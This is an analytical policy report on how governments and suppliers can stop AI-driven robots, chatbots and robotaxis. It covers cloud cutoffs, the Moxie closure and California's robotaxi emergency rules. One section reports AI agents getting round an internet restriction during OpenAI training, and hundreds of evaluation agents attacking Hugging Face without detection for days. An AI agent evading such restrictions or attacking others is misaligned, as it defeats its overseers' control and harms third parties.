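Suppose a warehouse in France had robots that used Fable 5 as their planning layer. The shutdown, at about 10 p.m. in Washington, would have come at about 4 a.m. on Saturday in France. The next time a robot requested a subtask, Anthropic's server would probably have returned an error. The robot's action layer runs elsewhere, so it could have finished shelving its current box, but then it would have had nothing to do. If a worker had asked it to put the damaged boxes by the door, it couldn't have worked out the steps.

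An error message is much more useful than no response, which a robot could mistake for a Wi-Fi failure. Programmers could have the robot enter a safe stop when it gets this message and keep working through ordinary interruptions. They could also have it switch to another model, which most owners would prefer.

The table shows three replacements that existed in June 2026. The times are rough estimates for changing the planner without testing it, and assume each model can interpret the robot's camera images.

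| Replacement | What the owner would have to do | Time | Who could withdraw it next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Change the name of the model in the robot's software | Minutes | Anthropic, or the US government through Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | Open an account with OpenAI and adapt the requests | Hours or days | OpenAI, or the US government through OpenAI |
| Kimi K2.7 on an on-premises server | Get a powerful enough server and install the model | Days or weeks, or less if the server is ready | Nobody outside the warehouse |

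Testing a new planner would probably take longer than switching to it. An action layer that learned from short commands such as "grasp the box" may perform badly if the new planner writes long sentences. The new planner may also be worse at refusing dangerous requests, since Google's planning models differ widely in this. Anthropic's comparisons don't help here because they covered software flaws, not robots. A careful owner might keep the robots idle for a week or more, while a careless or malicious one could have them moving again by the next morning.

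Legion, a Fable 5 customer, claimed that each day without the model eroded the company's ability to survive, Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. Legion had a reason to exaggerate because it was suing, and Opus 4.8 was available throughout. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it went offline, and a planner that had directed a warehouse for three years would be much harder to replace.

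A hosted action layer would be even harder to replace. If the owner had adapted a model to their own robots and it existed only on the provider's servers, they would have to find another suitable model and adapt it, which would require having kept their training recordings. With a model as adaptable as Google's local one, this could take only days, but it is more work than changing a name in a settings file.

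The order also gave customers a reason to prepare for the next one. Spencer Fane advises companies to demand that their suppliers show they can switch to a substitute, and Steptoe concludes that nothing critical should depend on a single model. A fleet operator who follows this advice will have a second planner tested and ready, so the next order might stop the robots for only a few seconds. Each order is therefore likely to make the next one less effective, at least against customers who can afford a second planner.

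### Unplugged from abroad

Customers outside the United States had the most reason to look for alternatives. The order applied to allies as much as to adversaries, and Anthropic already barred access from China. Nolan reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Nolan also cites Al Carns, a British member of parliament, who said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it was switched off.

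The American government had no quarrel with those hospitals, but they lost the model without warning or a transition period because of its dispute with a company in San Francisco. Mishcon de Reya points out that a foreign government doesn't have to be hostile for this to happen. Staff who lost a chatbot could have switched to another one, but if the hospital had used robots to move patients, somebody would have had to check at once that none of them had stopped halfway through lifting someone.

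Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) describes a conflict between the order and the administration's programme for selling complete American AI systems to allies. A hospital choosing between an American hosted planner and a model it can run itself now has to weigh the risk of another order. Choosing Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 wouldn't remove this risk, since they are American too. Running Kimi K2.7 on its own server would, and the Chinese government couldn't switch it off remotely either. The think tank CEPA argues that the episode helped Chinese competitors. If foreign buyers move to models they can download, the United States will lose some of the control the order relied on.

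### When a company stops its own models

A company can also switch off a model on its own initiative, as OpenAI did repeatedly in August and September 2026. On 18 August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August.

A second pause followed in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), on 20 September an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, got round a restriction on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that training run, then announced a much wider pause in training its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) instead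 links the pause to summer incidents involving US government websites.

OpenAI didn't need an export law to do any of this, and it could choose what to stop. The September pause covered training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use", meaning the use of models that can operate other software. A planning layer typically directs a robot by calling its skills as tools, so a provider could stop the robots it serves by turning off only tool use, while its chatbots kept running.

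But the press understood OpenAI's measure as a pause in training, which mostly hurts the company itself, while withdrawing a service also hurts paying customers. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused to withdraw its service when officials asked, and complied only when it faced criminal penalties. A company that runs the planning layer for thousands of commercial robots would have a similar reason to hesitate, especially if the evidence of danger was disputed.

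### OpenAI took days to trace an attack to its own agents

A company also has to know that something is wrong before it can decide to stop a model. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI acknowledges in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that it established only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

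The agents were taking part in one of OpenAI's own security evaluations. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. OpenAI was running the models itself, so it didn't face the privacy limits that stop a cloud company from reading a customer's data. It could see more of what its agents were doing than almost any host could see of a customer's robots, yet it missed hundreds of them for days. It moved to contain them once it noticed, so a faster switch wouldn't have shortened the delay.

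The company that hosts a robot's planning layer may receive thousands of images a second from kitchens and warehouses, but this helps only if a person or software checks them for signs of trouble. Even then, many harmful tasks look ordinary. For example, a request to carry a box to an entrance doesn't reveal what is in the box.

Someone who sees a robot force open a door can call the police within minutes, while the victim of a computer attack may not notice it for days. But unless the robot is registered, the police still have to trace its model provider.

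## Devices cut off by their suppliers: a voice-controlled gun turret and the Moxie robot

Suppliers can cut off AI devices without a government order, as two cases show. In January 2025, OpenAI cut off a developer who had filmed himself giving spoken orders to a motorised rifle through ChatGPT. The model provider was easy to identify because he had posted the video and addressed ChatGPT by name in it. A month earlier, Embodied, a small American company, had told parents that Moxie, its robot for children, would soon stop working because the company was closing.

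### A rifle that took spoken orders

The developer, known online as STS 3D, had mounted a rifle on a motorised device about the size of a washing machine. Tangermann's *Engineer Creates OpenAI-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle, Rides It Like Mechanical Bull* describes a video in which the developer tells ChatGPT that they are under attack from the front left and front right, and asks it to respond. The rifle swings to each side and fires what appear to be blanks, and a cheerful voice offers further help.

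The machine used OpenAI's Realtime API, which lets a customer's software hold a spoken conversation with a hosted model. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret*, the model interpreted the speech and returned directions in a form the machine could use. The developer's software then had to turn those directions into movements. Tangermann couldn't establish exactly how the developer had connected the model to the machine, and got no reply from him. But motors need commands many times a second, so local software almost certainly did the aiming. The hosted model would then have done very little planning, perhaps choosing from only a handful of commands.

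In another clip, which LatestLY reproduces from a social media post of 16 January 2025, the developer tells ChatGPT to start tracking the colour black. If local software did the tracking, the hosted model only had to switch it on, and cutting the link afterwards would not have stopped the rifle. LatestLY is a weak source, and it isn't clear whether he filmed the clip before or after the ban.

OpenAI's rules at the time banned customers from making or operating weapons with its models, and from automating some kinds of system that could affect people's safety. The weapons rule clearly covered the rifle, but the automation rule is more relevant to ordinary robots because it could apply to a machine that lifts patients or carries boiling water.

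### How OpenAI found out

Tangermann's *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* quotes a statement in which OpenAI claimed to have "proactively identified" the violation and told the developer to stop before the journalist got in touch. The statement doesn't explain how OpenAI learned of the rifle. It may have noticed something in the developer's requests, or an employee may have seen the video, which was already popular on Reddit. Gizmodo writes that OpenAI had viewed the video, but the statement it quotes doesn't mention this.

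The requests alone would have been hard to interpret, because someone playing a video game might also tell ChatGPT that they are under attack from the front left. OpenAI's servers received nothing that showed a real rifle unless the developer also sent images.

Until October 2022, OpenAI required all developers to submit their applications and wait for approval, according to the change log in its *Usage policies* (2026). In November 2022 the company dropped registration and switched to a combination of automated and manual monitoring. A government could require a similar declaration from anyone who connects a hosted model to a machine. Reviewing every application would be very expensive now that so many people use these models, but reviewing only those that control physical machines might be manageable.

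### What the ban left in place

The developer still had the rifle, the motors and his own software. Gizmodo points out that many open-source models could have done the same job. A simple program that recognises a dozen fixed phrases could also have triggered the same movements, as could a joystick. The ban kept OpenAI's product out of a weapon, which is a reasonable aim for a company, but it barely limited what the developer could do with the rifle. If he had been planning to shoot people, the police would have had to take the rifle to stop him.

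OpenAI's ban was at least selective, stopping one developer without affecting its other customers. OpenAI only had to close an account it could identify, whereas Anthropic in June 2026 had to sort its users by nationality.

### Use policies as private regulation

OpenAI wrote the rule, found that the developer had broken it and imposed the penalty. Its current policy, in force since 20 November 2026, lets customers appeal, but the appeal also goes to OpenAI. Use policies are therefore a form of private regulation, and for hosted robot models they may be the only regulation that applies on the day something goes wrong.

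Supplier cutoffs have advantages. A company can enforce its policy within hours, including in countries that have no law on robots. OpenAI's current policy also covers a lot of what a robot might do. It prohibits developing, buying or using weapons, and it requires human review before a customer automates high-stakes actions in areas such as critical infrastructure, medicine and the safety components of products. OpenAI also reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users "or anyone else". This lets it stop a robot that endangers a passer-by, even if the owner has broken no specific rule.

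The drawback is that the company can rewrite the policy or make exceptions. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a passage that banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, including weapons development and military uses, though it kept a narrower ban on weapons. In December 2024, about a month before it banned STS 3D, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, an American maker of drones and missiles, to develop defences against drone attacks. The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks developer who linked ChatGPT to weapons system* notes that OpenAI had military contracts of its own.

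This isn't necessarily hypocritical, because OpenAI can vet a defence company and write conditions into the contract, while nobody supervises a hobbyist with a rifle. Under the current policy, an exception covers only a particular partner, use and set of conditions. But OpenAI decides who gets one, so the policy restrains the people OpenAI doesn't want as customers much more than those it does. A government that relied on such policies to control armed robots would be letting a company that sells to armed forces decide who gets an exception.

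The policy also has a gap for robots. A business needs approval before it gives other people direct access to OpenAI's models, which should make it harder for a banned customer to return through a reseller. This requirement doesn't cover a business that only builds a model into its own product, so unless another rule applied, a manufacturer could use an OpenAI model to plan a warehouse robot's actions without telling OpenAI that the robot exists.

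### What Microsoft could see of an army's data

Enforcing a use policy is harder for a compute provider because it normally can't read its customers' data, and harder still if the customer is an army. Microsoft faced both difficulties in its dispute with Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency. The dispute didn't involve robots, but it is unusually good evidence of what a cloud company knows about a customer.

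On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of Palestinian civilians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, which reprints a later Guardian article, says the collection held up to 8,000 terabytes and was stored in a data centre in the Netherlands.

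In May 2025, Microsoft reported that an internal review and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents, and had found no evidence that the Israeli military had broken Microsoft's terms (Microsoft, 2025). It acknowledged that it could not see how customers use software on their own servers, or what the Israeli defence ministry does on other companies' clouds. Neither limit explains why the review missed recordings on Microsoft's own machines.

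After the article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate again. On 25 September 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some of the unit's services. Smith explains in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators never opened the customer's data. They used Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, emails and internal documents, and found that the ministry was using storage in the Netherlands and AI services. This supported parts of The Guardian's report. Smith says the newspaper's sources knew things that Microsoft could not find out without breaking its privacy commitments.

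Microsoft presumably had many of the same records in May, but a large amount of storage in the Netherlands could hold almost anything. It became evidence of surveillance only after someone made a specific allegation. Similarly, the records of a compute provider that serves robots could help confirm a report that a company's robots are breaking into houses, but they would be very unlikely to prompt the suspicion.

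Some Microsoft employees may have known more than the investigators. The Guardian reported that Microsoft and Unit 8200 had worked together since 2021 to move intelligence material to Azure. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that Microsoft investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters about the ministry's activities. When Microsoft closed the case in June 2026, it still hadn't examined the recordings. It announced stricter checks before signing contracts with security agencies and an anonymous channel for reporting concerns. Both measures rely on information from people, which seems sensible because Microsoft has promised not to look at the data.

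In a shareholder proposal, the social-justice group IPJC (2026) criticizes Microsoft's human rights checks for missing the misuse that The Guardian found. IPJC was campaigning to change Microsoft's conduct, but Smith's account supports this criticism.

### The customer had already left

Microsoft disabled only specified subscriptions, including some storage and AI services, and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. According to Arab News' *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls*, Microsoft still described its relationship with the ministry in June 2026 as a standard commercial one. A compute provider that can't look inside an account can therefore still stop part of it, if the customer has divided its work into separate subscriptions. If a robotics company used one subscription for each city, its provider could stop the robots in Lyon and leave those in Paris running.

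But according to The Guardian's sources, Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first article and about seven weeks before Microsoft disabled anything. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper, so the new location is unconfirmed. The digital-rights group EFF says Amazon didn't acknowledge a request it had sent.

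Moving so much data takes a while. Over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, 8,000 terabytes would need

(8,000 × 10^12 × 8) ÷ (100 × 10^9) = 640,000 seconds,

or a little over seven days. A robot company has much less to move. DreamZero's parameters take up about 28 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in under four minutes. The company would still have to rent chips from another provider and connect its robots to them, but if it prepared for this in advance, a cut-off might interrupt its work for less than an hour.

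A provider could prevent such a move by suspending the customer before investigating. This is probably right when a robot has just injured someone, but as a general practice it would let anyone with a plausible accusation shut down a competitor's robots for weeks.

Lawfare observes that Microsoft's decision makes private companies a check on state surveillance, because they hold "kill switches" over services that governments depend on. A company that hosted the planner for a police force's robots would be a similar check on the police. But according to The Guardian, Microsoft acted amid pressure from employees and investors. A company could face equally strong pressure to keep the police robots running.

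### Moxie stopped because its maker ran out of money

OpenAI and Microsoft both acted to enforce a rule, but Embodied, which made Moxie, didn't accuse anyone of breaking one. Moxie was a companion robot for children aged five to ten, according to Gizmodo, and Aftermath reports that it was still on sale when Embodied announced its closure in early December 2024. It cost $799, and some parents of autistic children used it to help their children practise communicating and managing their emotions.

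Moxie depended on the cloud for almost everything that made it useful. Popular Science reports that it used speech recognition, face recognition and a large language model, and that the language model needed a constant connection. HotHardware's *AI Robot Maker Pulls The Plug Forcing Children To Deal With Loss* explains that KidFilter, a safety filter that kept conversations to suitable topics, also ran in the cloud. The app parents needed to manage the robot's settings would stop working too.

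Embodied told owners in its *Closing FAQs* that the main investor in a new funding round had withdrawn at the last minute. The service would probably end within days, but the company couldn't give a date. Moxie would then lose all its interactive and learning functions. Embodied offered no refunds or repairs, though it promised to try to prioritize buyers from the previous 30 days if someone bought the company. Owners who had financed the robot would have to deal with their lender. Embodied also included a letter to help parents explain the closure to their children.

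A hosted model runs only as long as somebody pays for it. OpenAI had to act to stop the rifle, whereas Moxie would stop unless Embodied found more money. Since start-ups often fail, bankruptcy will probably stop many more robots than safety orders will. It is also the least selective way to stop them, since every Moxie lost its service regardless of what its owner had done. Embodied warned that it would have no staff to answer questions.

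### A replacement server, with the maker's help

Embodied had told owners that nobody could reproduce its cloud services locally. Less than three weeks later, on 20 December 2024, its chief executive, Paolo Pirjanian, announced that former members of the technical team were developing OpenMoxie, a server program that owners could run on a computer at home. According to the announcement, quoted in Techdirt's *Embodied Is Actually Trying To Release ‘Moxie’ Robots*, the program would preserve the robot's basic functions, and people with the right skills could add features or change how it behaved. The company also intended to publish the source code, according to OSnews.

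The robots first needed a software update from Embodied. In *Moxie Christmas Miracle*, a post on an owners' forum, Chris urged people to connect their robots to Wi-Fi that same day, because the update would be unavailable once Embodied's servers closed.

OpenMoxie got round the shutdown, but it was built by people who had worked for the supplier, and it reached the robots through the supplier's own update system. A company that had banned an owner for misuse wouldn't have sent that owner such an update. The owner would have had to break into the robot's software, which is sometimes possible but much harder than installing a program. STS 3D didn't need anyone's permission to connect his rifle to another model, because he controlled its software. Whether an owner can replace a hosted model therefore depends on who controls the onboard software as well as on what other models exist.

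A replacement server may also lack the original's safety checks. KidFilter was part of Embodied's cloud service, so somebody would have to rebuild it. An owner who can change how the robot behaves can also remove the new filter. The worst likely result with Moxie is an unsuitable conversation with a child, but a robot that can lift 50 kilograms might be missing the check that blocks dangerous instructions.

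The replacement may also depend on the cloud. If a family's computer is too weak to run a language model, their server has to pass the conversation to a hosted one, and the new supplier could also cut them off.

### Comparing the three cut-offs

| | Rifle | Moxie | Unit 8200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the supplier detected misuse | Unclear, but a video was circulating | There was no misuse | A newspaper reported it, and business records supported the report |
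| Who lost access | One developer | Every owner | One customer, for some services |
| What could replace the service | Another model, fixed voice commands or a joystick | A home server, after a last update from the maker | Another cloud company |
| When a replacement was possible | Probably within days | After some weeks | Before the cut-off |

There is no good evidence in either case of misuse that the supplier discovered it from the customer's data. Suppliers may sometimes do so without it being reported, since journalists hear about a ban mainly when the misuse is already public, and a company that closes the account of someone with a dangerous robot has little reason to announce it. The two cases are better evidence about how easily customers can replace a supplier, because publicity didn't make it any harder to find another model or another cloud.

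A selective cut-off usually requires an investigation, which can give the customer time to move. Microsoft's took almost six weeks, though Unit 8200 had apparently moved its recordings before the investigation began. Embodied had nothing to investigate, but it told families only that the service would probably end within days. Its servers were still running more than two weeks later, but the families, who had done nothing wrong, couldn't plan without a date.

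### Would continuity duties weaken control?

Embodied's terms of service allowed it to end the service at any time without notice, and the company told owners that the law required no specific notice period. A government could require suppliers to keep a device working for some time after they withdraw, or to help its owner do so. This would protect families like those who owned Moxie, but it could also make robots harder to switch off deliberately.

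The effect of a legal duty on suppliers depends on what it requires. A notice period is harmless when a company is closing or has decided to drop a product, but dangerous when a customer is misusing a robot, because the customer learns how long they have to find a replacement. The law could make an exception for danger, though suppliers might then describe an ordinary commercial decision as a safety measure. Doing so would be riskier if they had to give the owner a specific reason, which the owner could challenge before an outside body.

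Money set aside in advance would help customers without removing the point of control. An administrator could use it to keep the servers running while looking for a buyer, and could still cut off an individual robot. At an illustrative $3 a month to serve a robot like Moxie, a six-month reserve would be $18, or about 2% of the robot's price. A robot that sends a continuous stream of images to a large model would cost much more to serve.

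Another option is to require suppliers to deposit their server software with a third party, who releases it if the company fails. This is roughly what Embodied's staff did voluntarily, and it weakens control the most. Once the software is public, the third party can't restrict it to well-behaved owners, and a robot that accepts any server no longer has a supplier who can stop it. This hardly matters for a toy. For heavy or powerful robots, the third party could instead pass the software to a successor company, and the robots could accept only servers with that company's digital signature. The successor could then still stop the robots, but this works only if a company is willing to take over.

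A local fallback can strengthen control if it is limited. Suppose a hospital robot loses its planner while lifting a patient. If an onboard program could lower the patient onto the bed, move the robot out of the way and apply the brakes, a regulator could order a cut-off knowing what would happen to the patient. But if the program could do all of the robot's normal work for a month, the order would have almost no effect during that time. A rule on fallback should therefore specify which tasks the robot may continue and for how long. It might allow a robot to deliver meals slowly for one more day while staff make other arrangements.

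If suppliers had no duty to keep their services running, customers would have more reason to avoid the cloud, which could also weaken control. AppleInsider cited Moxie's closure as proof that AI should run on the device. If buyers of larger robots reach the same conclusion, they will choose onboard models that no supplier can withdraw. A hospital that can count on six months of service and a safe fallback has less reason to avoid the cloud, and its cloud-hosted robots remain within reach of a lawful order.

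A supplier has to meet this duty before selling the robot, whatever form the duty takes. Once a company has run out of money, fining it achieves little, and the engineers who could write a safe fallback may have left.

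## Robotaxi fleets: remote instructions and mass stoppages

A robotaxi, a taxi without a human driver, carries the computers that steer and brake it. It can drive without a hosted model, whereas Moxie needed its maker's servers to hold a conversation. But a fleet operator keeps a link to each car, and in places such as California it needs a government permit to run its cars on public roads, so regulators can control the cars through the operator.

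Robotaxis are the largest working example of this kind of control. Waymo, a sister company of Google, reported in a filing to California's utilities commission that it provides tens of thousands of paid driverless trips a day in the state.

### What the operator sends to the car

Waymo's cars treat a junction with failed traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. If a car's software can't determine that it is safe to go, it can send a question to a remote assistant, a person who works for the operator. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the assistant advises the car on the safest action but doesn't take control of it, and that the car then typically proceeds. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), operators around the world rely on remote staff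 to varying degrees. California's rules also provide for remote drivers, who can drive the cars themselves.

The operator also sends the cars new maps, limits on where and when they may drive, and software updates. It therefore has all four powers that a remote link can give, from seeing what a car is doing to changing its software. None of these powers requires the car's driving model to run in a data centre, so a regulator that wants to use them has to go to the operator rather than a cloud company.

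In California, an operator can't make its driverless cars more independent by removing their communication link. The *Order to Adopt*, the 2026 rules of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), requires the cars to have a link that reports their location and status. The operator has to monitor the car and the link continuously, use a redundant network, and describe what the car will do if the link fails. An operator that took a driverless car offline to avoid an unwelcome update, as the owner of a household robot can, would break the conditions of its permit.

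### Two minutes to redirect a fleet

California passed AB 1777 in 2024 to help police and firefighters deal with driverless cars. Its emergency provisions apply from 1 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* confirms that the DMV's matching rules took effect that day.

The law introduced the "emergency geofencing message", an instruction to keep driverless cars out of an area. Under the text published by FindLaw, a fire official dealing with a gas leak could use it like this:

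1. The official sends each operator a message that identifies the area, for example by a street address or coordinates, and states how long the cars must stay away.
2. Within two minutes, each operator has to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.
3. If the leak takes longer to repair, the official extends the time.

The operator must instruct the cars within two minutes, but the law sets no deadline for the cars to get out. The official has no direct connection to the cars, so nobody at the fire department needs to be able to steer them.

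Officials have to sign up for this in advance. The Office of Assemblymember Ting (2024), whose bill became the law, describes the geofencing as "opt-in". An official first notifies an operator that they want to send such messages, and the operator has 30 business days to provide the necessary information. A city that has not signed up before a disaster may have to telephone the operator instead.

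Operators must answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds whenever their cars are on public roads. The person who answers must know what the cars are doing, and must be able to immobilise a car, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs. Each car must also have a voice device that lets an official standing beside it reach the operator's staff within 30 seconds.

The geofencing power is narrow. It applies only in an emergency, which the law defines as a sudden event that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential services. The official must base the initial duration on a reasonable assessment and gets no access to the cars' cameras. The law allows any commonly available means of communication but doesn't specify how an operator should check who sent the message. Operators and officials would do well to agree on a method during the 30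 days, since a forged message could clear a district of robotaxis when there is no emergency.

### Tickets and permits

A robotaxi has no driver for police to ticket. Since July 2026, an officer who sees one break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which records the alleged violation, the time and place, and the car's licence plate. The operator must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent.

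Land Line, a truckers' magazine, reported in 2024 that critics objected that the law doesn't specify what happens to a company after a notice. The notice carries no automatic penalty, and under Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752* it doesn't create a presumption that the car is unsafe. The safety researcher Philip Koopman is less concerned. He says in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that keeping a tally may be enough to make it behave.

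The score matters because the DMV's rules let it demand more information after a notice and restrict or suspend the company's permit. It can limit the number of cars, or the areas, hours or weather in which they operate, or require a human to ride along. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) warns that a company whose cars violate a geofence may face restrictions or suspension, depending on the circumstances.

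| Measure | Who starts it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Call about a car | Emergency official | Operator answers within 30 seconds |
| Order to leave or avoid an area | Emergency official | Operator instructs its fleet within 2 minutes |
| Notice of noncompliance | Police officer | Operator informs the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if urgent |
| Ordinary restriction or suspension | DMV | After 30 days' written notice |
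| Immediate restriction or suspension | DMV | At once, for example if there is an imminent hazard |

An operator can ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request if the suspension was immediate, though the suspension stays in force in the meantime. The department must lift it once satisfied that the operator has dealt with the problem. Anthropic had none of these protections in June 2026. California's procedure isn't fully independent, because the DMV's director or someone the director appoints hears the case. The phrase "unreasonable risk" also leaves the department a lot of discretion, but an operator at least knows the possible grounds for suspension in advance.

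The permit also gives a robotaxi operator a strong reason to obey, because an operator that loses it can't get permission to use California's roads from anyone else. A customer who loses access to a hosted model can switch to another supplier.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights failed across the city, and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions or in the middle of them.

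Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but sometimes sent a request for confirmation to a remote assistant first. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited in the road for an answer. At a later city hearing, reported by The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said the cars had performed well early in the blackout, but the confirmation checks overloaded the system as the evening went on.

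A queue like this can grow quickly. If 15 questions arrive each minute and the remote staff can answer ten, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait 15 minutes for an answer. These numbers are illustrative, because Waymo's account doesn't include how many questions its staff received or could handle.

Some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first, according to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre. Answering the cars' questions in order of arrival doesn't help much if a car that has its answer is stuck behind one still waiting.

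Waymo's explanation is that too few people were available to handle the checks. It doesn't involve a failed data centre or a hosted model. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and hadn't adapted them to a blackout on this scale.

Sources differ on how many cars stalled. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) puts the number at over 1,500 robotaxis, but Waymo's filing counts only 829 of its vehicles in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. One car can stop several times, so the SFCTA's figure probably counts stops rather than cars.

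People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, about once for every 25 stoppages. First responders dealt with at least two of those 63 cases. Most of the other stoppages presumably ended when the car received an answer or found a way through.

The stoppages also delayed emergency services. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. The city's transport agency (SFMTA) told the utilities commission about three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response, but cautioned that the city's records can't give a complete picture. The city depended partly on Waymo for data about the stoppages. In January, Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company still wouldn't disclose the number of stalled cars.

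Waymo announced a little after 7 p.m. that it had suspended service, and said on Sunday afternoon that its cars were back on the roads (Mission Local (2025)). It had directed the fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to its depots in waves. This was better than cutting the link, which would have left the cars without answers or instructions.

It isn't clear how much the city influenced the decision. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called a Waymo chief executive that Saturday and asked for the cars to be removed immediately. Lightsource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* reports that Waymo may have acted because of his request. In its account, Waymo mentions only that city officials had urged residents to stay off the streets. The two explanations could both be true, but a mayor's phone call gives the city little control if the company disagrees.

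AB 1777 had already passed, but its emergency provisions weren't yet in force. They would have let officials order cars to stay out of the blackout area within minutes, which would probably have helped if done early. Ordering the cars already inside to leave might have made matters worse, because each would have had to cross more dark junctions and might have sent more requests to remote staff. In such a case, it would make more sense for the cars to park where they are if they can do so safely.

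Afterwards, Waymo began sending its whole fleet an update with information about regional power cuts, so that cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and training for first responders. The utilities commission took evidence from the company and the city, and the city's supervisors held a hearing. The DMV adopted its new rules four months later, but these mostly carried out plans that predated the blackout, including AB 1777.

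The update should make Waymo's cars depend less on answers from remote staff, but this needn't weaken control over them. The operator can still instruct a car to park even if the car never requests help. Control depends on the car accepting instructions and on the operator having enough staff to give sensible ones when hundreds of cars have trouble at the same time.

### The stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. and went to the scene with traffic authorities and Apollo Go staff, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

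The police did not say how many cars were involved. The usual figure of at least 100 comes from a traffic officer in a video published by the news outlet The Paper (The Express Tribune (2026)). Police reported no injuries. The doors could be opened from inside, but some passengers hesitated to get out because of the heavy traffic, GDN Online reports. Others filmed themselves calling customer service and getting no answer (The Star's *Wuhan police* (2026)).

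The cause is much less certain than in San Francisco. Police, citing preliminary findings, blamed a "system failure", a term that could cover many kinds of fault. Jiemian, a Chinese news site, reports that an automated message inside one car gave a "network issue" as the cause about half an hour into the disruption. It also quotes Zhu Xichan, a Tongji University professor commenting from outside Baidu, who thought a breakdown in communication was more likely. Baidu had made no public statement when Jiemian published its report.

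Separate mechanical faults wouldn't stop 100 cars on the same evening, so the cars almost certainly had a common point of failure. It could have been the network, a central service, or a faulty update or instruction from Apollo Go. In the first two cases, the cars would have needed something remote to keep moving, even if they drove themselves. In the third, they might have worked without a connection. The reports don't establish which happened, so they aren't evidence that Apollo Go's cars rely on a cloud-hosted model.

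The length of the stoppage is also unclear. Apollo Go's customer service told Jiemian that operations in Wuhan had resumed, but gave no details. The automated message suggests that at least one passenger waited half an hour.

Whatever the cause, cars that stopped in fast-moving traffic did not stop safely. A government that wanted to halt a fleet in an emergency would need to know that the cars would pull over first, and Wuhan's authorities had good reason to doubt that they would.

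The Chinese government responded by limiting the growth of the whole industry. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported at the end of April that the government had suspended new robotaxi licences, called for a review and barred companies from adding driverless cars to their fleets. Baidu's shares fell 3.9%, and its rivals' fell less. The measure put pressure on companies without stranding more passengers, since cars already in service could keep running. But it penalised companies whose cars hadn't stopped in Wuhan. California's rules, by contrast, would let the DMV restrict a single operator, or only its cars in one part of a city.

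### A recall without a garage

An operator can also change how a whole fleet drives. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, did this after an accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car had hit a woman and thrown her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over.

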